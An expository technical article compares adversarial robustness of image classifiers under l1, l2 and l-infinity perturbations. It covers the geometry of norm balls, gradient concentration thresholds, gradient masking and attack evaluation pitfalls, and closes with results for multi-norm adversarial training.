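The contrast is weaker than it appears from these accuracies, because Durgule recorded the cosines at a budget of 0.1, where the two networks' accuracies were 75.3% and 73.0%. Still, the networks had very different alignments despite being nearly equally robust at that budget, which supports the conclusion for this one dataset and architecture.

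## How much do the sets of allowed perturbations overlap in high dimension?

An attack may end anywhere in its norm's ball, not only at the best first-order step, so the shapes of the balls might explain why a defence against one norm fails against another. Araujo, Meunier and colleagues (2020) proposed an explanation of this kind in *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples*. A classifier that withstands every perturbation in an ℓ∞ ball also withstands any ℓ2 perturbation inside that ball, but it has no guarantee against the others. A square and a disc of equal area share 91% of their area. In high dimension, a cube and an ℓ2 ball of equal volume share almost none of their volume, so Araujo and colleagues concluded that a defence against ℓ∞ attacks is unlikely to work against ℓ2 attacks.

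Their theorem about volumes is correct, but the conclusion about attacks does not follow from it, and their own experiments fit it poorly.

### Balls of equal volume

According to the theorem, if the radii are chosen in each dimension d so that the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls have equal volume, the fraction of that volume they share tends to zero as d grows.

The reason is that nearly all points of a high-dimensional cube have almost the same length. If each coordinate of a random point is uniform between −1 and 1, its square is 1/3 on average, so the length of the point is close to √(d/3) ≈ 0.577√d. For a CIFAR-10 image (d = 3,072) this is 32.0, with a standard deviation of only 0.26. The ℓ2 ball with the same volume as the cube has radius

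(2/√π)·Γ(d/2 + 1)^(1/d) ≈ √(2/(πe))·√d ≈ 0.484√d,

which is 26.9 for CIFAR-10. A typical point of the cube is therefore about 20 standard deviations too long for the ball. Conversely, a typical point of the ball breaks the cube's limit of 1 in about 120 of its 3,072 coordinates.

To bound the shared fraction, Araujo and colleagues applied Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded numbers is likely to be from its expected value. The shared fraction is at most exp(−(d/3 − r²)²/d), where r is the radius of the ball. The bounds they printed do not follow from this formula. Araujo's doctoral thesis, *Building Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks with Toeplitz Matrices* (2021), gives much weaker bounds that do. The last column below estimates the actual overlap using Cramér's theorem, which gives the exact exponential rate at which the probability of such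 a deviation falls as more numbers are averaged.

| Images | d | Bound in the 2020 paper | Bound in the 2021 thesis | Estimated overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 784 | 10⁻¹⁴⁴ | 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻²¹ |
| CIFAR | 3,072 | 10⁻⁵⁷⁸ | 10⁻¹³ | 10⁻⁸¹ |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 10⁻²⁸⁹⁴⁶ | 10⁻⁶⁴² | 10⁻³⁹⁵⁷ |

The bounds from 2020 are smaller than the overlap, so they cannot be upper bounds. Correcting them does not affect the theorem, because the overlap is negligible in every row of the table.

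The theorem is a special case of an older result by Schechtman and Schmuckenschläger. Kabluchko, Prochno and Thäle (2017) derived that result in a new way in *High-dimensional limit theorems for random vectors in ℓpⁿ-balls*. If two balls have equal volume and one is enlarged by a factor t, then in high dimension the share of the other ball that it contains jumps from almost nothing to almost everything at one critical value of t. For an ℓ2 ball enlarged to contain a cube, the critical value is 0.577/0.484 ≈ 1.19, so increasing the ball's radius by 20% is enough to contain nearly all of the cube's volume. Matzberger and Prochno (2026), in *Large deviations and the asymptotic geometry of Lorentz balls*, proved a similar threshold for balls whose norm weights coordinates by their rank in size.

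In the reverse case, however, Sonnleitner and Thäle (2023) showed in *A note on critical intersections of classical and Schatten p-balls* that no fixed enlargement of the cube contains most of the ℓ2 ball in every dimension. The cube has to grow in proportion to √(log d), because a single large coordinate puts a point outside the cube, and the largest of d coordinates increases slowly with d.

### The overlap at benchmark budgets

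Araujo and colleagues used budgets of ε∞ = 0.031 and ε2 = 0.83 on CIFAR-10 to give the two balls equal volume. At RobustBench's budgets of 8/255 and 0.5, the overlap is a different fraction of each ball.

A random point of the cube has length about 1.00, twice the ℓ2 budget. The ℓ2 ball has about 10⁻⁶⁹⁷ of the cube's volume, so a random point of the cube almost never lies in the ball.

The coordinates of a random point on the sphere of radius 0.5 are approximately Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5/√3,072 ≈ 0.0090, so the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 ≈ 0.0314 is 3.48 standard deviations from zero. A Gaussian value falls outside this limit with a probability of about 0.0005. On average, 1.55 of the 3,072 coordinates exceed the limit, and the probability that none exceeds it is roughly e^(−1.55) ≈ 0.21. About a fifth of the sphere therefore lies in the cube. The same is true of the solid ball,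 since nearly all of its volume is close to its surface.

This share is very sensitive to the budget. It would be about 96% with ε2 = 0.4, but it is practically zero with the volume-matched value of 0.84.

Volume is also a poor measure of protection. Consider two ℓ2 balls around the same image, with radii 0.5 and 0.495. The smaller one contains only 0.99^3072 ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the larger one's volume, which is less than the thesis's bound for the cube and the ball on CIFAR. If a classifier withstands every perturbation in the smaller ball, an attacker needs more than 99% of the larger budget to fool it, yet the volume argument implies that it has almost no protection in the larger ball. Protection depends on whether the uncovered part of the ball contains perturbations that change the classifier's decision. That is determined by the gradient and by how far the correct class's score exceeds those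 of the other classes.

### Where do attacks land?

An attacker does not pick perturbations at random. The gradient-sign step has an ℓ2 length of 1.74 at RobustBench's budget, which puts it much further from the centre of the cube than a typical point in it. ℓ1 and ℓ2 steps change the coordinates with the largest gradient entries most.

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial ℓp-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, measured how often the examples that PGD found under one norm also satisfied the budget for another. They attacked networks without adversarial training, using fairly small budgets (ε1 = 2, ε2 = 0.1 and ε∞ = 2/255 for CIFAR-10). The table compares their measurements with the share of random points that would lie in the other ball, ignoring the limits on pixel values.

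| Perturbations from | Tested against | Random points inside | PGD examples inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 ball | ℓ∞ ball | 98% | 0% |
| ℓ1 ball | ℓ2 ball | almost 100% | 0% |
| ℓ2 ball | ℓ∞ ball | 96% | 16% |
| ℓ2 ball | ℓ1 ball | almost 0% | 0% |
| ℓ∞ ball | ℓ1 ball | almost 0% | 0% |
| ℓ∞ ball | ℓ2 ball | almost 0% | 0% |

In the first two rows, none of the ℓ1 examples lies inside either of the other balls, even though nearly all of the ℓ1 ball's volume does. The zeros for ℓ∞ attacks follow mostly from the sizes of the budgets, since changing 163 of the 3,072 values by the full 2/255 already exceeds the ℓ2 budget.

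The share of ℓ2 examples that lay in the ℓ∞ ball was 0.3% on traffic signs and 100% on handwritten digits and images of clothing, where the budgets were ε2 = 0.3 and ε∞ = 0.1. Even with these budgets, a guarantee for the ℓ∞ ball still did not cover the ℓ2 ball, which also contains perturbations that change one pixel by 0.3. One network for digits had a proven error rate of at most 4.4% under ℓ∞ attacks. Under ℓ2 attacks, Croce and Hein could not prove any limit below 100%, although the strongest attacks they tried raised the error rate only to 2.8%.

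An image can also have adversarial examples in regions where an attack does not end. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) ran ℓ1 attacks with an additional cap on the change to each coordinate, which confined the search to the intersection of an ℓ1 ball and a cube. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with ε1 = 4, ℓ1-APGD succeeded on 96.9% of correctly classified images without a cap and on 93.0% with a cap of 8/255. Most of these images therefore have adversarial examples in the intersection, even if an unrestricted ℓ1 attack ends outside it.

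To find them, the attack must stay within the cap while it searches. On a second network, with a cap of 16/255, ℓ1-APGD succeeded in 92.2% of cases when Shirian and colleagues enforced the cap at every step. When they clipped the perturbations only after the attack had finished, which leaves part of the budget unused, it succeeded in 46.7%.

On a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks, by contrast, ℓ1-APGD without a cap succeeded on 28.5% of images, and even the loosest cap tested, 64/255, prevented more than 5% of those successes. One would expect this if ℓ∞ training removes adversarial examples from the cube but leaves some of those outside it.

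Araujo and colleagues observed a similar shift for ℓ2 attacks. They ran PGD on CIFAR-10 with their volume-matched budgets and measured the average size of the resulting perturbations:

| Attack | Network | Euclidean length | Largest change to a coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | Ordinary | 0.83 | 0.075 |
| ℓ2 | Trained against ℓ∞ attacks | 0.83 | 0.200 |
| ℓ∞ | Ordinary | 1.40 | 0.031 |
| ℓ∞ | Trained against ℓ2 attacks | 1.64 | 0.031 |

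Even on the ordinary network, the ℓ2 attack's largest change to any coordinate was on average more than twice the ℓ∞ budget. For a random perturbation of the same length, it would be about 0.055. After ℓ∞ training, the ℓ2 attack concentrated much more of its perturbation in a few coordinates and ended further outside the cube. On the ℓ2-trained network, the ℓ∞ attack moved closer to a corner of the cube, whose distance from the centre is 1.72. Araujo and colleagues interpret both changes as attacks moving into the region that the defence does not cover. This is plausible, but ℓ∞ training could also produce the first change just by making the gradient more concentrated, since the ℓ2 step follows the gradient.

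PGD usually spends its whole budget, so its examples lie on the boundary of the ball. Araujo and colleagues therefore also used an attack by Carlini and Wagner that looks for the shortest ℓ2 perturbation that changes the predicted class. On the ordinary network, most of the examples it found lay inside both balls. After ℓ∞ training, most lay outside the cube but were still about as close to the original image in Euclidean distance. From this result, Araujo and colleagues concluded that ℓ∞ training leaves the ℓ2 robustness of a network "almost null". (Their caption gives the cube a half-width of 0.3, ten times the budget they use elsewhere. If this is not a misprint, most short perturbations would lie inside the cube on any ordinary network.)

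### How much protection carries over?

The accuracies that Araujo and colleagues report do not fit the phrase "almost null". They trained a large network, a Wide ResNet, in several ways and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD:

| Training | Unaltered images | ℓ∞ attack (0.031) | ℓ2 attack (0.83) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94% | 0% | 0% |
| On ℓ∞ attacks | 85% | 43% | 37% |
| On ℓ2 attacks | 85% | 37% | 52% |
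| On the more damaging of the two | 80% | 37% | 50% |
| On one of the two, chosen at random | 80% | 40% | 55% |

The ℓ∞-trained network kept 37% accuracy under the ℓ2 attack, compared with 52% for the network trained on that attack and 0% for the ordinary one. It gained about 70% of the benefit of ℓ2 training without training on any ℓ2 examples. The ℓ2-trained network gained 86% of the benefit of ℓ∞ training. The budgets were chosen to give the two balls equal volume, so the balls had almost no volume in common.

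The table supports a weaker claim, that training against the same norm as the attack works better than training against a different one. Training with a random choice between the two attacks gave the best ℓ2 accuracy and lowered accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks by only three points, although it also lowered accuracy on unaltered images. Araujo and colleagues also tested random noise as a defence. Adding noise to the inputs of an ordinary network gave at most 23% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks and 36% under ℓ2 attacks. Combining uniform noise with ℓ∞ training gave 40% under ℓ∞ attacks and 39% under ℓ2 attacks.

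Twenty steps of PGD may overestimate robustness, but the protection does not disappear under stronger attacks. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single ℓp-Threat Models* (Croce and Hein, 2021) evaluated a smaller ℓ∞-trained network with APGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size. The network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 83.7% on unaltered images, 48.1% under ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 8/255, and 59.8% under ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 0.5. Its accuracy fell to 7.7% under ℓ1 attacks with a budget of 12.

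The network was far more vulnerable to ℓ1 attacks, which can put large changes into a few pixels, than to ℓ2 attacks. Based on volume alone, we would expect the opposite. If we ignore the pixel limits, about 37% of this ℓ1 ball lies in the ℓ∞ ball, compared with 21% of the ℓ2 ball.

### Protection between the balls

A classifier can also be safe from perturbations that lie in neither of the balls on which it is robust. Croce and Hein showed that if a linear classifier withstands every perturbation in an ℓ1 ball and in an ℓ∞ ball, it also withstands every perturbation in their convex hull, which consists of all weighted averages of points in the two balls. Because the classifier's decision boundary is flat, if both balls lie on the same side of it, so does every weighted average of their points.

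The hull reaches much further than the union of the balls. Take the common CIFAR-10 budgets ε1 = 12 and ε∞ = 8/255. The shortest perturbation outside both balls changes one value by just over 8/255 and each of the others by about 1/255. Its Euclidean length is

√(ε∞² + (ε1 − ε∞)²/(d − 1)) ≈ 0.22,

so the union contains an ℓ2 ball of only this radius. For the hull, Croce and Hein proved that the radius is

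ε1/√(ε1/ε∞ − α + α²) ≈ 0.61,

where α is the fractional part of ε1/ε∞, here 0.5. The benchmark ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lies between the two radii. A linear classifier that is robust on the two balls is therefore automatically robust to ℓ2 attacks of the benchmark size, although many of these perturbations lie outside both balls.

The dual norms give a short derivation of almost the same number. Let w be the weights that determine the lead of the correct class over a rival, and let m be the size of that lead. Robustness to the ℓ1 attack means that ε1‖w‖∞ < m, and robustness to the ℓ∞ attack means that ε∞‖w‖1 < m. Since ‖w‖2² is never more than ‖w‖1·‖w‖∞, multiplying the two conditions gives

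√(ε1ε∞)·‖w‖2 < m.

The classifier thus withstands any ℓ2 perturbation of length up to √(ε1ε∞) ≈ 0.61. This radius does not depend on d, whereas the radius for the union shrinks as d grows. For d = 3,072, the hull's radius is up to 5.3 times the union's, depending on the ratio of the budgets.

Many neural networks are linear only within small regions of the input space, so the theorem applies to them only if both balls fit inside one such region. Croce and Hein therefore trained networks to have larger linear regions around the training images and decision boundaries further from those images. For CIFAR-10 and the small budgets above, they proved that one of these networks misclassifies at most 64.6% of images when the attacker may choose any of the three norms. Its error rate on unaltered images was 47.0%. For every other training method they tried, the proven limit was 98% or higher.

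For networks without such a guarantee, Croce and Hein conjecture that the theorem still holds approximately. To test this, they took the ℓ∞-trained network from above and trained it for three more passes through the data, using only ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks. Its accuracy under ℓ2 attacks rose from 59.8% to 68.1%. Four methods that also trained on ℓ2 attacks reached between 67.0% and 68.4%, so leaving out the ℓ2 attacks did not noticeably reduce accuracy. The result fits the conjecture but does not isolate the effect of the hull, because they also found that training on ℓ1 attacks alone gives good robustness to ℓ2 attacks.

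## Why does one input fall to an ℓ∞ attack and another to an ℓ2 attack?

An attack breaks an input when the correct class loses its lead. The size of that lead is the margin m, the score of the correct class minus that of its strongest rival, so the attack succeeds once it makes m negative. Let g now be the gradient of the margin instead of the loss. The attacker wants to lower the margin, so the best steps point against g, but the gain formula still holds. To first order, a perturbation within an ℓp budget ε lowers the margin by at most ε‖g‖q. The ℓ∞ attack therefore succeeds when

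m < ε∞‖g‖1,

and the ℓ2 attack succeeds when

m < ε2‖g‖2.

Replacing the loss gradient with the margin gradient often changes little. With two classes, the usual cross-entropy loss depends only on the margin, so both gradients lie on the same line and have the same θ and PR1. With more classes, the loss gradient combines the margin gradients for all rivals, each weighted by the classifier's probability for that rival. It lies close to the line of g when one rival has most of the weight.

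Dividing the margin by the dual norm of the gradient gives a first-order estimate of the distance to the decision boundary, m/‖g‖q. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) introduces FMN, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. Until FMN finds an adversarial example, it uses this estimate to set how far to enlarge its search.

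### The PR1 threshold

The ℓ∞ attack lowers the margin further than the ℓ2 attack when ε∞‖g‖1 is greater than ε2‖g‖2. Dividing both sides by ε∞‖g‖2 and squaring gives

PR1 > (ε2/ε∞)².

For RobustBench's CIFAR-10 budgets of 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2, the threshold is 15.94² ≈ 254, which corresponds to an angle θ of about 73°. The ℓ2 attack is stronger only if the gradient is effectively spread over fewer than one in twelve of the 3,072 coordinates. For a Gaussian gradient, which has a PR1 of about 1,956, the ℓ∞ attack lowers the margin 2.8 times as much as the ℓ2 attack.

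The threshold depends heavily on the budgets. With the volume-matched budgets of 0.031 and 0.83 that Araujo and colleagues used, it rises to about 717, or 61°. The threshold lies between 1 and d whenever neither ball contains the other. If ε2 is at most ε∞, the ℓ2 ball fits inside the cube, and the ℓ∞ attack is at least as strong on every input. If ε2 is at least ε∞√d, the cube fits inside the ℓ2 ball, and the ℓ2 attack is at least as strong on every input.

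Consider two CIFAR-10 images whose margin gradients both have Euclidean length 1:

| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| PR1 | 1,956 | 100 |
| θ | 37.1° | 79.6° |
| ‖g‖1 | 44.2 | 10 |
| Most that the ℓ∞ attack can lower the margin | 1.39 | 0.31 |
| Most that the ℓ2 attack can lower the margin | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Margin m | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Falls to | ℓ∞ only | ℓ2 only |

The ℓ∞ attack breaks input A but not input B, even though A has twice B's margin, because A's gradient is spread over far more coordinates.

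The outcome depends on both PR1 and r = m/‖g‖2, the first-order ℓ2 distance to the boundary. The ℓ2 attack succeeds when r < ε2, and the ℓ∞ attack when r < ε∞√PR1. Exactly one attack succeeds on input A only if its margin lies between 0.5 and 1.39. With a margin of 0.3 it would fall to both attacks, and with 1.5, to neither.

These conditions come from the gain formula, not from an experiment. One could test them directly by recording m, ‖g‖1 and ‖g‖2 for every image and comparing the predictions with the outcomes of strong attacks.

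Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the first-order account using averages over images. They trained CIFAR-10 networks of one architecture with several kinds of gradient penalty and adversarial training. Whichever method they used, a network's vulnerability to ℓ∞ attacks depended almost entirely on its average ‖g‖1, where g is the loss gradient. The average ‖g‖2 was almost exactly proportional to the average ‖g‖1, so they suggest that protecting against attacks under one norm also protects against attacks under others.

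However, two networks with the same average norms could have very different numbers of images like A and B. The attack budget was also only 0.5% of the pixel range, about a sixth of 8/255, and such a small budget favours a first-order account.

### Why a two-class linear classifier cannot disagree in both directions

A two-class linear classifier predicts the class from the sign of w·x + b. Its margin gradient is w at every input of one class and −w at every input of the other, so ‖g‖1 and ‖g‖2 never change. Each attack therefore breaks exactly those inputs whose margin is below a fixed level, ε∞‖w‖1 for ℓ∞ and ε2‖w‖2 for ℓ2. The attack with the higher level breaks everything that the other breaks, and possibly more. (Inputs that the classifier already gets wrong count as broken under both.)

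Suppose we adjust the budgets until both attacks break the same number of test inputs. One set of broken inputs still contains the other, and both sets are finite and the same size, so the two attacks break exactly the same inputs, whatever the angle between their steps.

A robustness curve shows the share of inputs that an attacker can break at each budget. For a linear classifier with weight vector w, changing the norm only stretches or compresses this curve. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) proved this for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) extended the proof to every p from 1 to ∞. An ℓ∞ attack with budget ε breaks the same inputs as an ℓ2 attack with budget ε‖w‖1/‖w‖2. If w has a PR1 of 1,956, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is equivalent to an ℓ2 budget of 1.39.

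The norm can still change which of two linear classifiers looks more robust, because each has its own ratio ‖w‖1/‖w‖2. Risse and colleagues give an example in which the curves of two classifiers cross under ℓ2 but not under ℓ∞, so one classifier is better at every ℓ∞ budget, but which one is better under ℓ2 depends on the budget.

To first order, the sets of inputs that the two attacks break are nested whenever PR1 is the same at every input, even if the gradient's direction varies. Each attack then breaks the inputs whose distance r is below a fixed level. For each attack to break some inputs that the other doesn't, PR1 must therefore be above the threshold at some inputs and below it at others. When success rates match, any disagreement must go both ways, because the number of inputs that only the ℓ∞ attack breaks equals the number that only the ℓ2 attack breaks.

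### What makes concentration vary between inputs?

The direction perpendicular to a curved decision boundary changes along the boundary. Göpfert and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier in two dimensions whose boundary is the parabola x₂ = x₁². At the bottom of the curve, the perpendicular direction lies along an axis, so its PR1 is 1. Where x₁ = 1/2, it is diagonal and its PR1 is 2.

The point (0, −1) lies directly below the bottom of the parabola, and the point (1.21, −0.46) lies diagonally below the place where x₁ = 1/2. Both are at ℓ2 distance 1 from the boundary, but their ℓ∞ distances are 1 and 0.71. If we move the first point up to (0, −0.85), both of its distances become 0.85. With budgets of ε2 = 0.9 and ε∞ = 0.8, the first point falls only to the ℓ2 attack and the second only to the ℓ∞ attack. Such variation can arise in many more ways in a deep network, because the gradient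 can change from one small region of the input space to the next.

Having several rival classes can produce the same effect without any curvature. Let m_k be the correct class's lead over rival k, and g_k the gradient of that lead. An attack succeeds if it can eliminate any one of these leads. According to Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, the nearest rival for a linear classifier is the one with the smallest

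m_k/‖g_k‖q.

The nearest rival class can depend on the norm of the attack, because q does. Suppose a linear classifier correctly labels an image as a ship. The score for "ship" minus the score for "cat" has the margin and gradient of input A, and the score for "ship" minus the score for "dog" has those of input B. Under ℓ∞, the boundary with "cat" is 4.6/255 away and the boundary with "dog" is 10.2/255 away. Under ℓ2, the boundary with "cat" is 0.8 away and the boundary with "dog" is 0.4 away. The smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that fools the classifier therefore changes the label to "cat", while the smallest ℓ2 perturbation changes it to "dog".

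This image falls to both attacks at the benchmark budgets. With this three-class linear classifier, a ship with the same small lead over "cat" but a large lead over "dog" would fall only to the ℓ∞ attack, and one with a large lead over "cat" but a small lead over "dog" would fall only to the ℓ2 attack. The condition based on m can be wrong because it uses only the strongest rival, while a correct prediction requires checking every rival. For the original image, the strongest rival is "dog", with a lead of 0.4, and the condition wrongly predicts that the ℓ∞ attack will fail.

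Pintor and colleagues found that attacks on the same image do not always end in the same class. In one case, most attacks caused a ship to be classified as an airplane, while FMN caused it to be classified as a dog with a much smaller perturbation. This comparison was between attack algorithms, not norms. So when an ℓ∞ attack and an ℓ2 attack end in different classes, the norm may not be the cause, because one of the attacks may have missed a nearer class.

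Pixel limits are a third source of variation, and they affect even two-class linear classifiers. In an image with only black and white pixels, each value can move in only one direction, so the limits typically block about half of the changes the attacker wants to make. If the blocked coordinates account for half of Σ|gᵢ| and half of Σgᵢ², the effective PR1 falls by half. The ℓ∞ attack then loses half its gain, but the ℓ2 attack loses only 29% because it can move its budget to the other coordinates.

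For example, let w have length 1 and a PR1 of 400. On a mid-grey image, the ℓ∞ attack can lower the margin by 0.63 and the ℓ2 attack by 0.5. On a black-and-white image, the figures are 0.31 and 0.35. So a grey image with a margin of 0.55 falls only to the ℓ∞ attack, and a black-and-white image with a margin of 0.33 falls only to the ℓ2 attack. The theorems about linear classifiers do not cover this case, because they assume the perturbed input can take any value.

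### Curvature and masked gradients

The first-order conditions use the gradient at the original input, but the margin may curve within the ball. If the margin has curvature H along a step of Euclidean length L, the step leaves a margin of

m − (first-order reduction) + ½HL².

At the benchmark budgets, the sign step is about 3.5 times as long as the ℓ2 step, so the same curvature has about 12 times the effect. On input B, a curvature of 0.8 cancels the ℓ2 step's overshoot of 0.1 past the boundary, while on input A, a curvature of only 0.39 cancels the sign step's overshoot of 0.59. Predictions for the ℓ∞ attack are therefore less reliable than a large overshoot suggests. Curvature in the other direction helps the attacker, so an attack can succeed on inputs that are safe according to the first-order condition.

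The repeated ℓ2 step of Mehouachi and Jabari can meet its convergence condition even when the first-order prediction is wrong. For the margin of input B, the condition is a curvature below 1, so with a curvature of 0.8 the repeated step would converge even though the single step fails.

The account fails more completely when a network masks its gradients, so that the gradient at the input is a poor guide to the effect of larger changes. Suppose a network rounds every pixel to black or white before it classifies a digit. Tiny changes then have no effect, g is zero, and both conditions predict that every attack will fail. If the image is purely black and white, an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.3 does fail, but an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 2 can push 15 pixels past the halfway point, which may well change the prediction.

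Training can mask gradients without explicit rounding. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh found that training networks against ℓ∞ attacks on the MNIST digits masks their gradients from attacks under other norms. Training on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together did not prevent this. The resulting network seemed to resist gradient-based ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, but its accuracy was only 52% when they added gradient-free attacks.

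Pintor and colleagues provide further evidence that masking can depend on the norm. They ran several attacks on MNIST networks, tuned each attack separately for every image, and recorded the median size of the perturbations needed to fool the network. The table gives the smallest and largest medians among the attacks. (It omits one ℓ2 attack that has no reported median on the last network.)

| Network | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
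|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.134–0.138 | 1.41–1.49 | 5.57–6.60 |
| Trained on ℓ∞ attacks | 0.330–0.339 | 1.23–4.22 | 2.95–5.81 |
| Trained for provable ℓ∞ robustness | 0.402–0.421 | 0.79–2.97 | 1.96–109.4 |

On the undefended network, different attacks find roughly the same median perturbation size under each of the three norms. On the two defended networks they still agree under ℓ∞, but under ℓ1 the largest median is up to 56 times the smallest. Pintor and colleagues suggest that noisy gradients and flat regions around the original images hinder the early steps of an attack. On the network trained on ℓ∞ attacks, the weakest ℓ2 attack needs perturbations of length 4 to break half of the images, although a length of 1.23 is enough. A comparison of norms that relied on this attack would wrongly count many of these images as vulnerable only to ℓ∞ attacks.

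### Is the difference due to the norm or to the attack?

The statement "this input falls only to ℓ∞" is only as reliable as the ℓ2 attack that failed, because a failed attack does not prove that an input is safe. The successful ℓ∞ attack does prove that the input is vulnerable under that norm.

Some attacks fail because they stop too early. DeepFool treats the nearest decision boundary as flat, steps to it, and repeats this until the predicted class changes. It then stops, even if a smaller perturbation would also work. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that this greedy method may not find the smallest perturbation, but report that the ones it finds are very small in practice. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) examines why it can miss the smallest one.

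Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' comparison of DeepFool with FGSM mixes the effect of the norm with the effect of the algorithm. On one CIFAR-10 network, FGSM's perturbations were on average about five times as long as DeepFool's in Euclidean length. The angle between the steps explains part of this difference, because a sign step must be 1/cos θ times as long as a normalised-gradient step to cross a flat boundary, or 1.25 times for a Gaussian gradient. But the comparison also used the same FGSM budget for every image, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of the images, so most images received a larger perturbation than they needed. FGSM also takes only one step, while DeepFool can adjust its direction between steps.

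Even attacks with many steps can miss vulnerable inputs, and may miss more under one norm than another. Pintor and colleagues compared FMN with PGD on a VGG16 network for ImageNet, allowing each attack 1,000 queries. Under ℓ∞, both succeeded on 49.0% of images. Under ℓ1, FMN succeeded on 39.8% and PGD on only 30.4%. In a comparison of the two norms using PGD alone, at least nine percentage points of the difference in success rates would come from PGD missing vulnerable images under ℓ1.

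One way to detect such failures is to compare two attacks when one's allowed perturbations are a subset of the other's. Shirian and colleagues ran capped ℓ1 attacks in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*. Any perturbation that respects the cap is also available to the uncapped attack, so the cap cannot make more images vulnerable. Yet on a vision transformer for ImageNet, the success rate of ℓ1-APGD rose from 63.5% without a cap to 67.25% with a cap of 4/255. The uncapped attack must therefore have missed adversarial examples within its budget for at least 3.75% of the images, and the higher success rate is not evidence that spreading the perturbation makes the attacker more powerful.

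Running several attacks under each norm reduces the risk of such mistakes. The distance an attack finds is an upper bound on the true minimum, so Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, keep the smallest distance that any attack finds for each image. They compared their combinations of attacks with AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks behind RobustBench's rankings, on 13 defended networks. Under ℓ1, their combination matched or beat AutoAttack on 8 networks when it used 4,000 queries per image, and on all 13 when it used 12,000.

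An adversarial example found under one norm can also be a starting point for a search under another. FMN can start from any misclassified point, which it first moves back towards the original image until it is close to the boundary. To check whether an image falls only to ℓ∞, one can therefore start an ℓ2 search from the successful ℓ∞ example. If this search finds a perturbation within the ℓ2 budget, the image is vulnerable under both norms and the original ℓ2 attack missed it. If it does not, the difference between the norms is more credible, but only a proof that no such perturbation exists would confirm it.

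## How often do the broken inputs differ, and can one classifier resist every norm?

Papers rarely publish the result of every attack on every image, but some of their tables show how much the results differ between attacks. Researchers who train a classifier against several norms usually report its accuracy under each attack and its union accuracy, the share of images it classifies correctly under all of them. Those images also count towards each single-norm accuracy, so the lowest single-norm accuracy minus the union accuracy is the share of images that the classifier gets right under the most damaging attack but wrong under at least one other.

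Suppose that 100 test images include ten like input A above, which only the ℓ∞ attack breaks, and ten like input B, which only the ℓ2 attack breaks. The other 80 resist both. Accuracy is then 90% under each attack, but union accuracy is 80%. If both attacks broke the same ten images, accuracy under each attack and union accuracy would all be 90%. The single-norm accuracies alone therefore can't show whether the attacks break the same images.

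When two attacks have different success rates, the difference is the minimum share of images that only the more successful attack breaks. If 90% of images resist one attack and 60% resist another, at least 30% resist the first and fall to the second.

The subtraction works only if union accuracy is computed image by image. *Generalist++* (2025) uses "union robustness" to mean the average of the accuracies under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. An average is never below the lower of the two, so the subtraction would give zero or a negative share.

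### Networks trained against several norms

The simplest way to train against several norms is to attack each training image once under every norm and train on the example with the highest loss. Tramèr and Boneh introduced this "max" strategy in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, along with an "avg" strategy that trains on all the examples. Both multiply the computation needed for the attacks by the number of norms. Maini, Wong and Kolter's method, MSD, instead runs a single attack that computes the best step under each norm at every iteration and keeps the one that gives the highest loss.

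Methods that need less computation draw one norm at random for each attack. SAT draws from ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, while Croce and Hein's E-AT draws only from ℓ1 and ℓ∞. This is in line with their convex-hull theorem, under which robustness to those two norms gives a linear classifier much of its ℓ2 robustness.

*RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) combines the "max" strategy for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ with a penalty. For images that the network classifies correctly under the ℓ∞ attack, the penalty pulls its predictions on the ℓ1 example towards those on the ℓ∞ example. RAMP also mixes in part of the weight updates from ordinary training. The accuracies support the choice of ℓ1 and ℓ∞, since these two attacks reduce accuracy the most. Jiang and Singh's stated reason is that those balls have the largest volumes, but at the benchmark budgets the ℓ1 ball has the smallest volume of the three.

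The table gives their comparison for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with budgets of 8/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. The figures are averages over five training runs, and those for the older methods come from Croce and Hein. The last column is the ℓ∞ accuracy minus the union accuracy.

| Training | Unaltered | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union | Resist ℓ∞, fall to another |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 83.9% | 40.7% | 68.0% | 54.0% | 40.4% | 0.3% |
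| Avg | 84.6% | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 40.1% | 0.7% |
| E-AT | 82.2% | 42.7% | 67.5% | 53.6% | 42.4% | 0.3% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% | 43.9% | 1.0% |
| Max | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% | 1.7% |
| RAMP | 81.2% | 46.0% | 65.8% | 48.3% | 44.6% | 1.4% |

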